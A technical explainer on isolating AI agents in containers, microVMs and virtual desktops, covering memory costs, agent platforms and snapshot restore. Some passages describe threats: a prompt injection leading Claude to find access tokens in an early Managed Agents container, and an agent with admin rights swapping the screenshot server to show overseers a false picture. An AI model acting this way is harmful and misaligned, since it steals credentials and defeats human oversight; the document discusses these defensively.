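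A desktop agent needs much more than a first program. The guest still has to start a display, a window manager and a browser, which can take many times longer than booting the kernel. Providers can hide the wait by keeping machines ready in advance or by restoring them from snapshots. AWS kept a small pool of ready guests even for Lambda, because 125 milliseconds was too slow when a customer was waiting. The average size of such a pool follows from Little's law,

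$$L = \lambda W,$$

where $L$ is the number of machines in preparation, $\lambda$ the number needed per second and $W$ the time each takes to prepare. At eight guests a second and 0.125 seconds each, the pool needs one machine. If a full desktop took 20 seconds, the same demand would require 160, all of them using memory while they waited.

### The options side by side

The table uses Firecracker as the microVM and QEMU as the full virtual machine. The memory figures for the two VMMs come from Agache and colleagues, who measured a trimmed build of QEMU. *What Is a Firecracker microVM?*, from the hosting company Fly.io, puts the baseline memory for a conventional virtual machine at hundreds of megabytes.

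| | Container | gVisor | MicroVM | Full virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Shared with the host | gVisor's own, running as a host program | The guest's own | The guest's own |
| Host code exposed | Most of the kernel's system calls | The Sentry, with 53 to 68 system calls behind it | KVM and a few devices, with 24 to 36 system calls behind them | KVM and up to 40 or more devices, with up to 270 system calls behind them |
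| Start-up | Milliseconds | No Linux kernel to boot | About 0.1 to 0.2 seconds; around 1 second with a standard Ubuntu kernel | Usually seconds; less for a trimmed build |
| Memory overhead | Very little | The Sentry's own memory | About 3 MB for the VMM, plus the guest's kernel | About 131 MB for the VMM, plus the guest's kernel |
| Guest systems | Programs for the host's kernel | Linux programs that use supported features | Linux and OSv, a small specialised system | Almost any, including Windows |
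| Graphics | Display drawn in software, or a shared graphics card | Display drawn in software | No graphics device; display drawn in software | Virtual graphics card, or a real one assigned to the guest |

MicroVMs can still display web pages and spreadsheets despite the limits shown in the graphics row. AWS's *Announcing the Firecracker Open Source Technology* rules out graphics, accelerators and direct access to hardware, but a program in the guest can draw the screen in ordinary memory and send it over the network. This approach would be a poor fit for video editing or 3D design.

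### Why memory sets the limit

Agache and colleagues described servers with up to 1 TB of memory, enough for about 8,000 of Lambda's smallest programs at 128 MB each. If an agent's desktop needs 4 GB, only about 250 fit on the same server. At 150 starts a second, the server would be full in under two seconds, and starting desktops faster would not let it hold more.

The choice of VMM doesn't save much memory either. Firecracker's 3 MB overhead is less than 0.1% of a 4 GB desktop, and QEMU's 131 MB is only about 3%. AWS cared so much about overhead because QEMU's would double the memory needed for a 128 MB Lambda program. For a team running desktops, Firecracker's smaller attack surface is a better reason to choose it.

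Most of the memory goes to the guest's own system. Each virtual machine holds its own kernel, browser and cache of recently used files, even when another guest on the host holds the same data. Containers on one host can share some of these. A host could keep a single copy of memory pages that are identical across guests, but AWS advises turning this off on Firecracker hosts that serve different customers, because one guest could use timing differences to learn what another has in memory.

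An agent also spends much of its time waiting for the model's next action. The host can give the agent's processor time to another guest during the wait, but the agent's memory stays occupied. Agache and colleagues estimate that memory makes up about 40% of a server's cost, so an idle guest still costs about 40% as much as a busy one.

#### Promising more memory than the host has

Since few guests use their full allowance at once, a provider can promise more memory than it owns. AWS ran Lambda with up to ten times as much memory promised as available, and tested ratios above twenty. Agache and colleagues call this a statistical bet. It works best when the guests are unrelated.

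If each of $N$ unrelated guests uses $\mu$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the host needs roughly

$$\mu + \frac{z\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

per guest, where $z$ depends on how rarely the host may run short. Take an average of 1 GB and a standard deviation of 0.5 GB. To have enough memory 99.99% of the time, $z$ is about 3.7 if demand follows a bell curve, so a host with 100 guests needs about 1.19 GB for each. If all the guests peaked together, it would need 2.85 GB for each. A company that starts 100 agents on the same batch of invoices at nine in the morning is close to that second case.

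The largest capacity claims depend on guests being idle, and agents in the middle of a task can't all be idle at once. Unikraft, which sells a microVM platform, advertises more than 100,000 microVMs on one server and quotes a customer who runs that many databases on a single machine. Even with 1 TB of memory, that would leave about 10 MB for each database, so most of them must be idle at any given moment.

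Processors sometimes run out before memory. *AQUIFER* (Hu, Li and Yang, 2026) cites measurements from Microsoft's cloud in which 25 to 35% of installed memory went unused because customers had already reserved all the processors for their own use. Agents that share processors while they wait, however, are likely to hit the memory limit first. Hu and colleagues also found that 82.8% of the memory pages in saved microVMs running nine small cloud programs contained only zeros. The share would surely be lower for desktops, but the figure shows how far a guest's memory allowance can exceed what it uses.

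### Returning memory during a task

The host supplies a page of memory when the guest first uses it, but doesn't automatically get the page back when the guest has finished with it. Suppose an agent runs a test program that briefly uses 2 GB. When the program ends, the guest's kernel marks the pages as free for other programs in the guest, but the host may keep 2 GB of physical memory allocated to the guest for hours.

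Wu, Liao and Gu (2026) explain in *Tide* why the usual remedies work badly for agents. The host can move pages that the guest hasn't touched for a while to disk, but it can't tell whether an untouched page belongs to a harness waiting for the model or to a program that has ended, so it may spend time saving data that will never be read. The host can also shrink the guest's allowance, but an allowance that suits a waiting harness is too small for the next big program, which may then stall or crash. Even when the host knows which pages are free, they may be mixed with pages still in use. Hosts generally handle memory in 2 MB blocks because that speeds up the double translation of addresses, and taking back part of a block means splitting it.

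Tide, a modified version of Firecracker and its guest kernel, uses information the harness already has about when it is waiting and when a program has ended. It gives the harness and each program the agent runs their own regions of memory, made up of whole 2 MB blocks. A small helper program called Anchor sits between the harness and everything else.

When the harness calls the model, Anchor forwards the request. If the wait lasts beyond a short grace period and nothing else in the harness is busy, Anchor pauses the harness and has the host move the harness's region to disk. Anchor has the host restore it once the model finishes reasoning, before the harness needs it. When a program ends, Anchor keeps its output and has the host discard the program's whole region. Anchor skips these steps for quick commands, such as listing a folder.

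Wu and colleagues replayed recorded runs of six command-line tasks, including scheduling meetings and merging tables, with one run per task on each of three harnesses.

| Harness | Reduction in backing memory | Increase in harness time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 45.3% | 5.1% |
| OpenClaude | 41.0% | 1.1% |
| Codex | 34.2% | 1.9% |

Backing memory here means the real memory the host supplied, added up over the length of the run, minus what the guest already held at the start. The gain in agents per host would therefore be smaller than percentages such as the 45.3% reduction suggest. In a separate test of eight short tasks, the six that normally took over a second ran within 1.7% of their usual time.

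#### Tide on a desktop

Six tasks with one recorded run each can show that the idea works, but they are weak evidence of the savings on other work. A desktop agent would probably gain less from discarding finished programs, because it keeps the same browser and spreadsheet open between actions. Moving idle memory to disk could still help if the memory were loaded back before the next click.

Tide also raises some security concerns. AWS tells operators to disable swapping (moving memory to disk) on Firecracker hosts that serve different customers, as one defence against side channels, but half of Tide depends on swapping. Tide also adds a virtual device through which the guest tells the host what to discard. The hypervisor checks each request against its own translation tables, so an agent that sends false requests should be able to damage only its own guest, but the device still adds host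 code that handles guest data.

Tide also assumes that the harness runs inside the guest. If the harness ran outside, the guest would have no harness memory to save. The harness would still signal to the host when the agent was waiting, so the host could move an idle desktop to disk.

### Agent platforms built on microVMs

#### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AgentCore is AWS's service for running agents. AWS's *microVMs* describes how AgentCore gives each session (one continuing interaction with an agent) a microVM with its own processor allocation, memory and files. The microVM shuts down after 15 minutes of inactivity, or after eight hours at most, and AWS then clears its memory. A newer version of the service starts sessions from snapshots and reclaims memory as the agent releases it, so customers pay for what their agents are using.

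AgentCore isolates each session in a microVM but, according to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, leaves developers to match sessions to users and doesn't enforce the match. If a programming mistake sends two users' requests to the same session, both users' data ends up in one microVM, where the hypervisor can't keep it separate.

AgentCore normally runs the harness and the commands the agent chooses in the same microVM. The microVM protects AWS and its other customers, but an agent that gains full control of it also controls the harness. Developers can get more separation by using AgentCore's browser tool, which gives each browser session its own microVM, according to AWS's *Session management*. A hostile web page that took over the browser would still be outside the harness's microVM.

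InfoQ (2026) reported in August that AWS had added larger virtual machines to AgentCore for longer jobs, to complement microVMs. Several agents can work in one of these machines and, according to AWS, share a file system. This is convenient for a team of coding agents, but one agent that follows a planted instruction could alter the others' work.

#### Docker Sandboxes

Docker, the container software company, adopted microVMs for a different reason. Coding agents often need to build and run containers themselves. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) notes that doing this inside a container usually requires extra privileges, which weaken the container's isolation. In a microVM, the agent can have full administrator rights and its own copy of Docker without this problem, because both belong to the guest.

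Docker Sandboxes, which launched in April 2026, runs on developers' own computers. Firecracker needs Linux and KVM, so Docker wrote a new VMM that uses Apple's Hypervisor framework on Macs, Microsoft's equivalent on Windows and KVM on Linux. Developers get the same product on all three, but Docker has to maintain a VMM that is much younger than QEMU or Firecracker. An article on Docker's site also warns against applying Firecracker's 125-millisecond boot time and 5 MB memory overhead to Docker's VMM.

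The launch article promises "no path back to the host" and says microVMs remove the old trade-off between safety and convenience. But Docker's technical documentation, *Architecture*, says the sandbox uses more resources because each one contains a whole virtual machine and its own copy of Docker. It also says the standard command for starting an agent shares the current folder with the guest, so the agent's changes immediately affect the real files. Some of the agent's tools can also run on the host. Users who want a tighter boundary can create a sandbox without a shared folder or have the agent work on a private copy of the code.

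## Virtual desktops for agents that need a screen

A coding agent can work in a microVM that has only a command line. An agent that fills in forms on an expense site also needs a display and a pointer. A virtual machine in a data centre has no monitor or mouse, so either the VMM or the guest has to provide virtual ones. The choice affects which operating systems the agent can use and how much host code a hostile guest can reach.

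### Making a screen without a monitor

The VMM can emulate a graphics card. The guest's operating system loads a driver for the card and writes the picture into the card's memory. The VMM reads the picture, sends it to a remote viewer, and passes the viewer's mouse movements back through an emulated mouse. Because the VMM emulates hardware, almost any operating system will work, and a person can watch the machine from the moment it starts, including the installer and any error before the login screen. But graphics cards are complicated, and emulating one adds host code that a hostile guest can attack.

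The other option is a virtual display inside the guest. Linux programs normally draw to the screen through a display server, which also passes them the user's clicks and keystrokes. Xvfb (X virtual framebuffer) is a display server that keeps the picture in ordinary memory and needs no graphics card. A window manager on top of it adds title bars and lets windows move and overlap. Remote-desktop software in the guest sends the picture out over the network.

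In *OS-Wizard*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) recorded agents working in specialised programs, such as the molecular viewer ChimeraX, in Ubuntu guests running under QEMU. They set up and debugged the guests using QXL, a graphics card that QEMU emulates. For the recordings, they started QEMU with no graphics card and ran Xvfb in the guest instead, because they couldn't reliably restore the QXL card's state from a snapshot. Xvfb keeps its picture in the guest's memory, so a snapshot saves it with everything else there.

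Their virtual screen measured 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. At the usual four bytes per pixel, one picture takes

$$1{,}920 \times 1{,}080 \times 4 \approx 8.3\ \text{MB},$$

or about 0.1% of the 8 GiB that each guest had. The screen itself is therefore cheap, and the browser and other programs account for most of the memory. Sending 30 uncompressed pictures a second would take about 2 gigabits a second, which is why remote-desktop software compresses the picture and usually sends only the parts that have changed. An agent needs much less than a person watching live, because it may take only one screenshot per turn.

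### One screenshot and one click

Suppose the agent's guest uses Xvfb, the harness runs on another machine, and Firefox has the expense site open.

1. Firefox draws the page and hands the result to Xvfb, which stores it in the guest's memory. The picture has not left the guest.
2. The harness requests a screenshot from a small server program in the guest. That program copies the picture from Xvfb, compresses it and sends it out through the virtual network card. The VMM handles the screenshot only as network data.
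3. The harness shrinks the image to fit the model's limits. Anthropic rejects oversized screenshots, and its sample code calculates the scale factor for a screen of width $W$ and height $H$ as

   $$s = \min\left(1,\ \frac{1568}{\max(W,H)},\ \sqrt{\frac{1{,}150{,}000}{WH}}\right).$$

For a 1,920 by 1,080 screen, $s$ is about 0.745, so the model receives an image of 1,429 by 804 pixels.
4. The model finds the Submit button at (512, 742) in the smaller image. The harness divides both numbers by $s$ and gets (688, 996) on the real screen. Without this step, the click would land 176 pixels too far left and 254 pixels too high.
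5. The harness sends the click to the server program in the guest, which has Xvfb treat it as a mouse event. Xvfb works out which window is under the pointer and passes the click to Firefox.
6. Firefox responds and redraws the page. Anthropic's sample code waits half a second after a click so the next screenshot doesn't show a page that is still changing.

Liu and colleagues' model instead gives positions on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, whatever the screen size, and the harness converts them to pixels. On their screen, one horizontal step on the grid is 1.92 pixels. Rounding to the nearest step makes no difference when clicking a button, but it could matter when dragging the thin border between two spreadsheet columns.

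They also turned off screen blanking, screen locking and automatic sleep. Otherwise, an agent that waited too long for the model could find a black screen or a password prompt. People could watch the desktop through x11vnc, a remote-desktop server, on a different network port from the one used for the agent's actions.

### Linux, Windows and macOS guests

A virtual display suits Firecracker well because it needs no extra device on the host. It works easily on Linux because the display server is an ordinary program that a developer can swap for another.

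Windows is harder to fit into a stripped-down microVM. It needs firmware to boot, which Firecracker doesn't provide, and a wider range of standard hardware once it is running. After booting, it can run without an emulated graphics card because its Remote Desktop service supplies a virtual display, so Cloud Hypervisor can be enough. But Remote Desktop shows nothing if Windows fails to start, so administrators who have to install or repair guests usually also want an emulated screen, which QEMU and Microsoft's Hyper-V both provide.

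macOS has the tightest limits. On current Macs, a macOS guest needs Apple's own processor and Apple's Virtualization framework. A provider can't put macOS guests on its ordinary Linux servers. Apple's licence has also long restricted macOS to Apple computers and allowed only two extra copies in virtual machines on each Mac, and the framework refuses to start a third macOS guest. A team that wants 100 macOS desktops at once would need 50 Macs, whereas one large server could hold that many Linux desktops.

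The licence also limits what those copies can be used for, mainly developing and testing software and personal, non-commercial use. An agent that files a company's expenses doesn't obviously qualify. Companies that rent out Macs for software development have to lease the whole computer to one customer for at least 24 hours, so they can't give a fresh Mac to a different customer every few minutes. For most teams, macOS guests make sense for testing Mac software, and an agent that does general office work is easier to run on Linux or Windows.

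### Where to put the harness

The harness needs a key to call the model, and it usually keeps a log of the session. If it runs inside the guest, an agent that gains enough control there can read the key and alter the log. In Modal's instructions for running Anthropic's reference desktop on Modal's cloud service, for example, the developer passes an Anthropic key into the sandbox because the harness runs there. An attacker who obtained the key could call the model at the developer's expense.

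Anthropic had a similar problem with Managed Agents, its hosted service for long-running agents. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design that kept the harness, the session log and the agent's workspace in a single container. An attacker only needed a prompt injection that got Claude to read the container's settings and find access tokens. The attacker could then have used those tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered limiting what the tokens could do, but decided not to rely on that because it would have meant guessing what an increasingly capable model couldn't do with a limited token.

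Anthropic moved the harness and the log out of the container and made the tokens unreachable from inside it. The harness now sends the container a named action with input and gets a result back. If the container crashes, the harness reports a failed action to Claude, which can ask for a new container. If the harness crashes, a replacement reads the log and continues from the last event.

The change also cut the median wait for the first word of a response by roughly 60%, because the model no longer had to wait for a container before starting. A desktop agent would probably gain less, since it often needs a screenshot on its first turn. Managed Agents doesn't yet support Anthropic's computer-use tool, so the 60% figure comes from other kinds of work.

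With a virtual desktop, the harness sends clicks and keystrokes to the guest and receives screenshots. If the agent has a command line, the harness also sends commands and receives their output. The key and the log stay outside the virtual machine. But the screenshots are only as trustworthy as the guest, because an agent with administrator rights could replace the server program that takes them and return a false picture. Emulating a graphics card would move the capture to the host, but the guest would still control what is drawn. For a later investigation, the harness's record of the actions it sent is better evidence than the screenshots.

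#### When the harness runs on the user's computer

Moving the harness outside the guest can also remove a protection, depending on where the harness goes. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for general office work, originally ran entirely inside a Linux virtual machine on the user's computer. Even then, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the user's credentials stayed in the host's password store, and the guest received only a limited token for the session. No program outside the guest could grant an exception, so a planted instruction could not obtain one.

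But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork did not work at all. Anthropic therefore moved the harness onto the host and left only code execution in the virtual machine, so Claude could still reply and help the user fix the fault. Anthropic says the security impact was minimal, because the virtual machine still restricts the files and network connections available to the code.

The harness does more than send code to the guest. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, it also reads and writes files in the folders the user has connected, fetches web pages and runs local plugins directly on the host. The app's own permission checks control these jobs, not the hypervisor, so a mistake in the checks could expose other files on the computer even if the virtual machine worked perfectly. It is safer to run the harness on a separate server that holds none of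 the user's files, and to have it do little except call the model and pass on actions.

### Real desktops and their boundaries

#### Anthropic's reference environment

Anthropic's reference environment for developers is a Linux desktop in a Docker container. It uses Xvfb as the display, Mutter as the window manager and Tint2 as the panel. A person can open the desktop in a web browser and watch the agent work. The developer supplies the host, which might be a laptop or a rented server.

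Anthropic notes that the container, which also holds the harness, can serve only one session at a time and must be restarted or reset between sessions if necessary. Any files or logins from earlier tasks therefore remain for as long as the developer leaves the container running. This is reasonable for the demonstration Anthropic intended. A developer using it with real accounts should at least move the harness out and put the container inside a virtual machine.

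#### Claude Cowork

Cowork's virtual machine has its own Linux kernel and runs on the user's own computer, under Apple's Virtualization framework on a Mac or Hyper-V on Windows. It separates sessions by giving each its own user account, which suggests that several sessions share one virtual machine and therefore one kernel.

Cowork's virtual machine runs shell commands and the code that Claude writes, but it isn't a virtual desktop. Cowork's computer-use feature clicks on the user's real screen.

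Cowork can now also work in the cloud, which is the only option for users of Anthropic's newest interface. Anthropic creates a temporary environment on its own servers for each session and removes it afterwards. That environment can't reach the user's home or company network. But Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* lists computer use among the features that still need the desktop app open and connected on the user's computer. Someone told that Cowork runs in an isolated cloud environment could easily assume that its clicks happen there too.

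The virtual machine on the user's computer also hides activity from the company's security software, because monitoring programs on the host show it as a single opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

#### Windows 365 for Agents

Since 2021, Microsoft has sold Cloud PCs, Windows desktops that employees use over the internet. A version for AI agents became generally available in June 2026, according to Microsoft (2026). Each Cloud PC is a virtual machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud, under Microsoft's own subscription (Microsoft, *Windows 365 for Agents*, 2026). The customer chooses the disk image, region and size, and manages Windows with the same tools it uses for employees' computers. Microsoft runs the host and the hypervisor, so the customer has to trust Microsoft to configure both correctly.

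Suppose a company's agent must enter invoices in an accounting program that runs only on Windows. The model and the harness, which Microsoft calls an orchestrator, run outside the Cloud PC. The harness requests a machine, and the service reserves one from a pool that the company's administrators set up. The harness then sends each click or keystroke through a relay to a client program inside Windows, which carries it out. An employee can watch through a separate channel and take over the mouse and keyboard, for example to type a password, then hand control back.

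Both the viewer's computer and the Cloud PC make outgoing connections to Microsoft's service, so the Cloud PC doesn't have to accept connections from the internet. This avoids the common mistake of leaving the remote-desktop port open to anyone on a home-made virtual desktop.

A session can last from seconds to hours. It ends when the agent reports it has finished, when a policy stops it, or when it has been idle too long. Microsoft then resets the Cloud PC and returns it to the pool, or quarantines and replaces it if it failed a health check. An employee's Cloud PC, by contrast, keeps its files and settings from one day to the next. Microsoft ties the agent's access tokens to the machine it is using, and says no credentials survive the reset.

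Some of the Cloud PCs run Linux. Microsoft uses them for the web browsing done by Researcher, an agent in its Copilot office assistant. Browsing doesn't need Windows, so there is little reason to run the heavier system.

#### E2B and Cua

The company E2B rents out microVM sandboxes for agents, including one with a Linux desktop. The harness usually runs elsewhere, in the developer's program, and controls the desktop over the network. The developer sets a time limit, after which the machine shuts down unless the program has extended the limit or paused the machine. This setup suits short tasks that start from the same clean desktop.

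Cua is an open-source project for running computer-use agents in virtual machines. Prasakis calls it heavy because it boots complete macOS guests on the user's own Mac, and he left it out of his comparison of coding sandboxes because it serves a different purpose. A complete macOS guest is hard to avoid if the agent needs real Mac programs. The user decides when to delete a guest, so it may last for months and accumulate logins and old files. A careful user would keep an unused copy and make a new guest from it for each task.

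#### The options compared

| Product | Isolation unit | Who runs the host | How long the machine lives | Where the harness runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's reference environment | Docker container | The developer | Until the developer resets it | Inside the container |
| Claude Cowork, on the user's computer | Linux virtual machine, for code only | The user | Probably shared by several sessions | On the host |
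| Claude Cowork, in the cloud | Temporary environment, with computer use outside it | Anthropic | One session | On Anthropic's servers |
| Windows 365 for Agents | Azure virtual machine | Microsoft | Reset after each session, then reused | Outside the virtual machine |
| E2B desktop | MicroVM | E2B | Until a time limit set by the developer | Usually outside the microVM |
| Cua on a Mac | Full virtual machine | The user | Until the user deletes it | Usually outside the virtual machine |

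The term "virtual desktop" covers most of these products, but it describes only what a person or model sees and controls, not how strong the isolation is. Daytona, whose sandboxes OpenAI uses in its example of a desktop agent, offers both shared-kernel sandboxes and microVMs, according to Prasakis's survey. Huang and colleagues ran whole Linux desktops in containers and compared them with guests under KVM. Liu and colleagues combined the two by putting their agents in QEMU virtual machines and running each QEMU process inside a Docker container.

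All of these virtual desktops could produce identical screenshots, so a buyer comparing them has to ask which kernel the agent's programs call and who else's programs run on the same host.

### Agents on the user's own desktop

When an agent works on the user's own screen, no virtual machine separates its actions from the user's files and programs. People accept this because it saves a lot of setup. The right files are already there, the accounting program is already configured, and nobody has to sign in again.

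Huang and colleagues describe the alternatives as unsatisfactory. A cloud desktop protects the user's computer, but the user has to move data and programs to a machine that a provider controls. A second physical computer also contains the damage, but it is expensive and lacks the user's current work. Their solution is to run the user's desktop in a container and give the agent a quick copy of it. This protects the original files from mistakes, but the copy includes the user's logins, so it offers much less protection against an agent that sends data out or acts on a website.

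Products that work directly on the user's screen often ask for permission before risky steps. Anthropic's experience with its coding agent, Claude Code, suggests that people soon stop reading such requests. Anthropic reports that users approved about 93% of the prompts and paid less attention as the prompts became more frequent. The 93% alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless. But a person who has just approved 30 clicks is unlikely to study the next one closely, and in an office program the harmful click may look much like the others.

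Letting an agent work on the user's real desktop is easiest to justify for a short task with the user watching, such as changing a setting in a program that exists only on that computer. For an agent that reads strangers' email or runs overnight, a separate desktop is worth setting up, even if the user has to log in to one or two accounts there. Those accounts are still at risk, but the agent can't reach the rest of the user's logins and files.

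## How a whole machine is saved, restored and copied

An agent can lose hours of work even on its own desktop. Halfway through an expense report, it might overwrite the spreadsheet or close the browser and lose everything it has typed. If the desktop runs in a virtual machine, the host can save a snapshot of the whole machine before the mistake and restore the machine to that state afterwards.

Snapshots also let an agent try several courses of action from one state. The harness can save the desktop with a form half filled in, start three copies, have the model try a different menu in each, and keep the copy that gets furthest. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which this kind of search raised success on OSWorld's desktop tasks. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent playing a Mario platform game scored 15 times as high when it could retry from saved points.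 Retries help more in platform games than in most office work, so gains this large are probably rare in other tasks.

Both uses depend on speed. A harness that saves the machine before every risky click can't afford to wait several seconds each time.

### Disk snapshots and full snapshots

A disk snapshot saves only the virtual disk. A full snapshot, as QEMU defines it, also saves the guest's memory and the state of its processors and virtual devices.

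A guest restored from a disk snapshot has to boot and start its programs again. It loses open tabs, unsaved text and half-completed forms, which existed only in memory. Virtuozzo's *Domain state capture using Libvirt*, a guide to a common tool for managing virtual machines, compares this to restarting a computer after a power cut, since some writes may not have reached the disk. A helper program in the guest can finish those writes before the snapshot is taken, but the guide notes that this works only with a guest the operator trusts. An agent with administrator rights could tamper with the helper.

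Disk snapshots are enough when all the agent's work is in files. *SPROUT* (2026), a system for training coding agents, saves the disk but not the memory after every turn, and returns to an earlier turn by booting a fresh microVM from that turn's disk. An agent in the middle of a web form needs a full snapshot, which also saves memory.

Full snapshots take more space and don't work with all hardware. Red Hat's *Saving and restoring virtual machine state by using snapshots* advises setting aside at least as much disk space as the guest has memory. If the guest directly uses a physical device, Red Hat supports saving the guest's memory only with certain network cards and NVIDIA virtual graphics cards. A desktop with its own physical graphics card would therefore usually be limited to disk snapshots.

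### Saving and restoring one desktop

Liu and colleagues describe the complete procedure for their QEMU guests, each with 8 GiB of memory and a 64 GiB virtual disk. A controller program outside the guest manages the snapshots.

1. **Start.** The controller puts an empty disk layer on top of a base image and boots the guest. The guest's writes go into the new layer, so the base image never changes.
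2. **Save.** The controller pauses the guest and has QEMU export the memory, processor state and device state to a file. It then shuts QEMU down and preserves the disk layer as it stands. The disk and the memory file now form a matching pair.
3. **Continue.** The controller puts another empty layer on top of the preserved disk, restarts QEMU and loads the memory file. The guest carries on from where it stopped, and its writes go into the newest layer.
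4. **Restore.** To go back, the controller stops the guest and throws away its newest layer. It puts a fresh layer on the preserved disk and starts QEMU with the matching memory file.

Since the guest never writes to the saved pair, the controller can restore it any number of times. If it saved the desktop at 10:00 with an expense form half filled in, a restore at 10:05 would bring back the browser with the same text in the form. Anything the agent had already submitted to the expense site would stay there.

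The harness also has to handle the model's session history, which may describe actions that the restore has undone. *SPROUT* pairs each saved disk with the conversation up to the turn when it was saved. Planarian instead gives the model a description of the restored state and the results of earlier attempts, so the model can avoid repeating a failure.

Saving every state could take 800 GiB for just 100 memory files, at up to 8 GiB each. Liu and colleagues therefore saved only the states that looked most useful for branching, such as those just after a new page opened. To reach any other state, the controller restored the nearest earlier saved state and replayed the actions in between. Snapshots alone cut the average number of replayed actions only from 15.7 to 14.2. The average fell to 2.7 when the team also ran the last part of each branch straight through instead of going back to a saved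 state after every action.

After each replayed action, the controller compared a screenshot with the recorded one and retried up to ten times if they differed. A matching screenshot is useful evidence, but programs can differ in ways that don't show on the screen. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes saving containers with a browser's memory included. It compares screenshots and task results before and after a restore, and acknowledges that these checks don't prove the two states are identical.

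### When disk and memory do not match

A guest's kernel keeps recently used files and parts of the disk's index in memory. Suppose the controller restores the memory from 10:00 with the disk from 10:05, and the agent saved a new spreadsheet at 10:03. The kernel's records date from 10:00, so they still list the spreadsheet's disk blocks as free. The next time a program saves a file, the kernel may write it to those blocks. Two files are then assigned the same blocks, and at least one of them is corrupt.

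If a sandbox rolls back only the files, a running program keeps working from file contents that no longer exist on disk, as Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaBox*.

According to Firecracker's snapshot documentation, Firecracker saves the guest's memory and device state, but the operator has to copy the disk files and should do so before resuming the guest. When Firecracker loads a snapshot, it does only a basic check for accidental damage. Operators therefore have to protect the stored files, because an attacker who could alter a snapshot could control every machine that starts from it.

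The display has to match as well, so Liu and colleagues used Xvfb instead of an emulated graphics card. An emulated card keeps some of its state in the VMM, outside the guest's memory, and the VMM must export that state and rebuild it exactly. Huang and colleagues run the display inside the agent's container for a similar reason. If it ran on the host, restoring the container would not restore the windows, clipboard and pointer.

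### Copy-on-write disks

The disk layers in this procedure use copy-on-write, so several machines share one stored copy of the data and duplicate only what they change. QEMU's *Live Block Device Operations* calls the lower image the backing file and the upper one the overlay. QEMU writes the guest's changes to the overlay. To read a block, it checks the overlay first, then the backing file if the block isn't there.

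A new overlay is almost empty, so creating one takes about the same time for a 64 GiB disk as for a small one. Many desktops can share one base image, which saves a lot of disk space in a large fleet.

But long chains of layers slow down reading. Huang and colleagues measured this on OverlayFS, a layered file system that containers commonly use. Reading data from the lowest layer took about 1.3 milliseconds with no extra layers and 5.7 milliseconds with 50. A harness that added a layer after every action would reach 50 within one long task unless it merged old layers.

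The size of the unit copied matters too. OverlayFS normally copies a whole file when a program first changes any part of it, so adding one message to a 300 MB mailbox would copy all 300 MB. A virtual disk avoids this because it handles numbered blocks rather than files. Dong and colleagues got a similar result for files with a file system that copies only the 4 KB blocks that change.

### Saving only the memory that changed

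The same idea works for memory. Firecracker can take a full snapshot, which contains all the guest's memory, or a "diff" snapshot, which contains only the pages changed since the last one. KVM tracks which pages the guest has written to, which takes some processor time.

Suppose the agent's desktop has 8 GiB of memory, or about 8.6 GB, and the host can write 2 GB per second. A full snapshot takes

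$$\frac{8.6\ \text{GB}}{2\ \text{GB/s}} = 4.3\ \text{s}.$$

If the agent's last action changed 200 MB, saving only those pages takes

$$\frac{0.2\ \text{GB}}{2\ \text{GB/s}} = 0.1\ \text{s}.$$

Over 50 actions, the totals are 215 seconds and 5 seconds. Changes in practice may well be this small. In the searches by coding agents that Dong and colleagues studied, each step changed on average 12.2% of process memory and about 0.005% of the file data.

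A diff snapshot can't start a machine by itself. Someone first has to copy its pages onto the full snapshot, in the right order if there are several diffs. The calculation also leaves out fixed delays, such as pausing and resuming the guest, which can take longer than writing the data.

### Loading memory on demand

Reading 8.6 GB at 2 GB per second before resuming the guest would take over four seconds. Firecracker instead resumes the guest almost immediately and reads each page from the snapshot file when the guest first accesses it. If the guest changes a page, the new version goes into private memory, so several microVMs can share one file. The operator must not delete or change that file while any of them is running.

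QEMU's *Fast Snapshot Load* describes a version with two threads. One fetches the pages the guest is waiting for, while the other loads the rest in the background. Both mark the pages they have claimed, because loading a page a second time could overwrite changes the guest has made since.

On-demand loading moves part of the wait to after the restore, so the desktop appears quickly but its first few clicks may be slow. Fetching memory pages over a network makes these delays longer. Brooker (2022), an AWS engineer, warned that fetching each page this way when the guest needs it would soon cancel out the time saved by using a snapshot.

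Hu and colleagues' system, Aquifer, deals with this by sorting the pages first. In the small cloud programs they studied, only 5.5% of pages were in regular use. Aquifer drops the many pages that contain only zeros, keeps the busy ones in a pool of memory that nearby servers can read directly, and puts the rest in spare memory elsewhere in the data centre. It copies the busy pages into the guest before resuming it and fetches the others when the guest needs them.

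On emulated hardware, Aquifer completed requests 2.2 times as fast as Firecracker, but only 1.1 times as fast as an earlier system that also loads the busy pages in advance. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from choosing the right pages. This may be harder for a desktop, because an agent might open the browser after one restore and the spreadsheet after the next, whereas a small cloud program does much the same work each time.

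### What saving and restoring costs an agent

Dong and colleagues compared six ways of saving and restoring sandboxes, using recorded searches in which coding agents fixed bugs in open-source Python projects. One method used CRIU, a Linux tool that saves running processes to disk. CubeSandbox and E2B save whole virtual machines. The researchers ran E2B on their own server rather than using its hosted service. All the methods that saved memory saved only the changes.

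| Method | Average time to save | Average time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files, then replay the agent's actions | 313 ms, once per search | 14.2 s |
| Firecracker snapshots with a layered disk | 648 ms | 2.57 s |
| CRIU with copied files | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 424.7 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |

A search involved about 26 saves and 28 restores on average, so replaying actions would add more than six minutes to each one, while E2B would add about 40 seconds. Each restore by replay took 14.2 seconds. Copying files took only 4% of that time, and restarting the agent's software and repeating its earlier actions took the rest.

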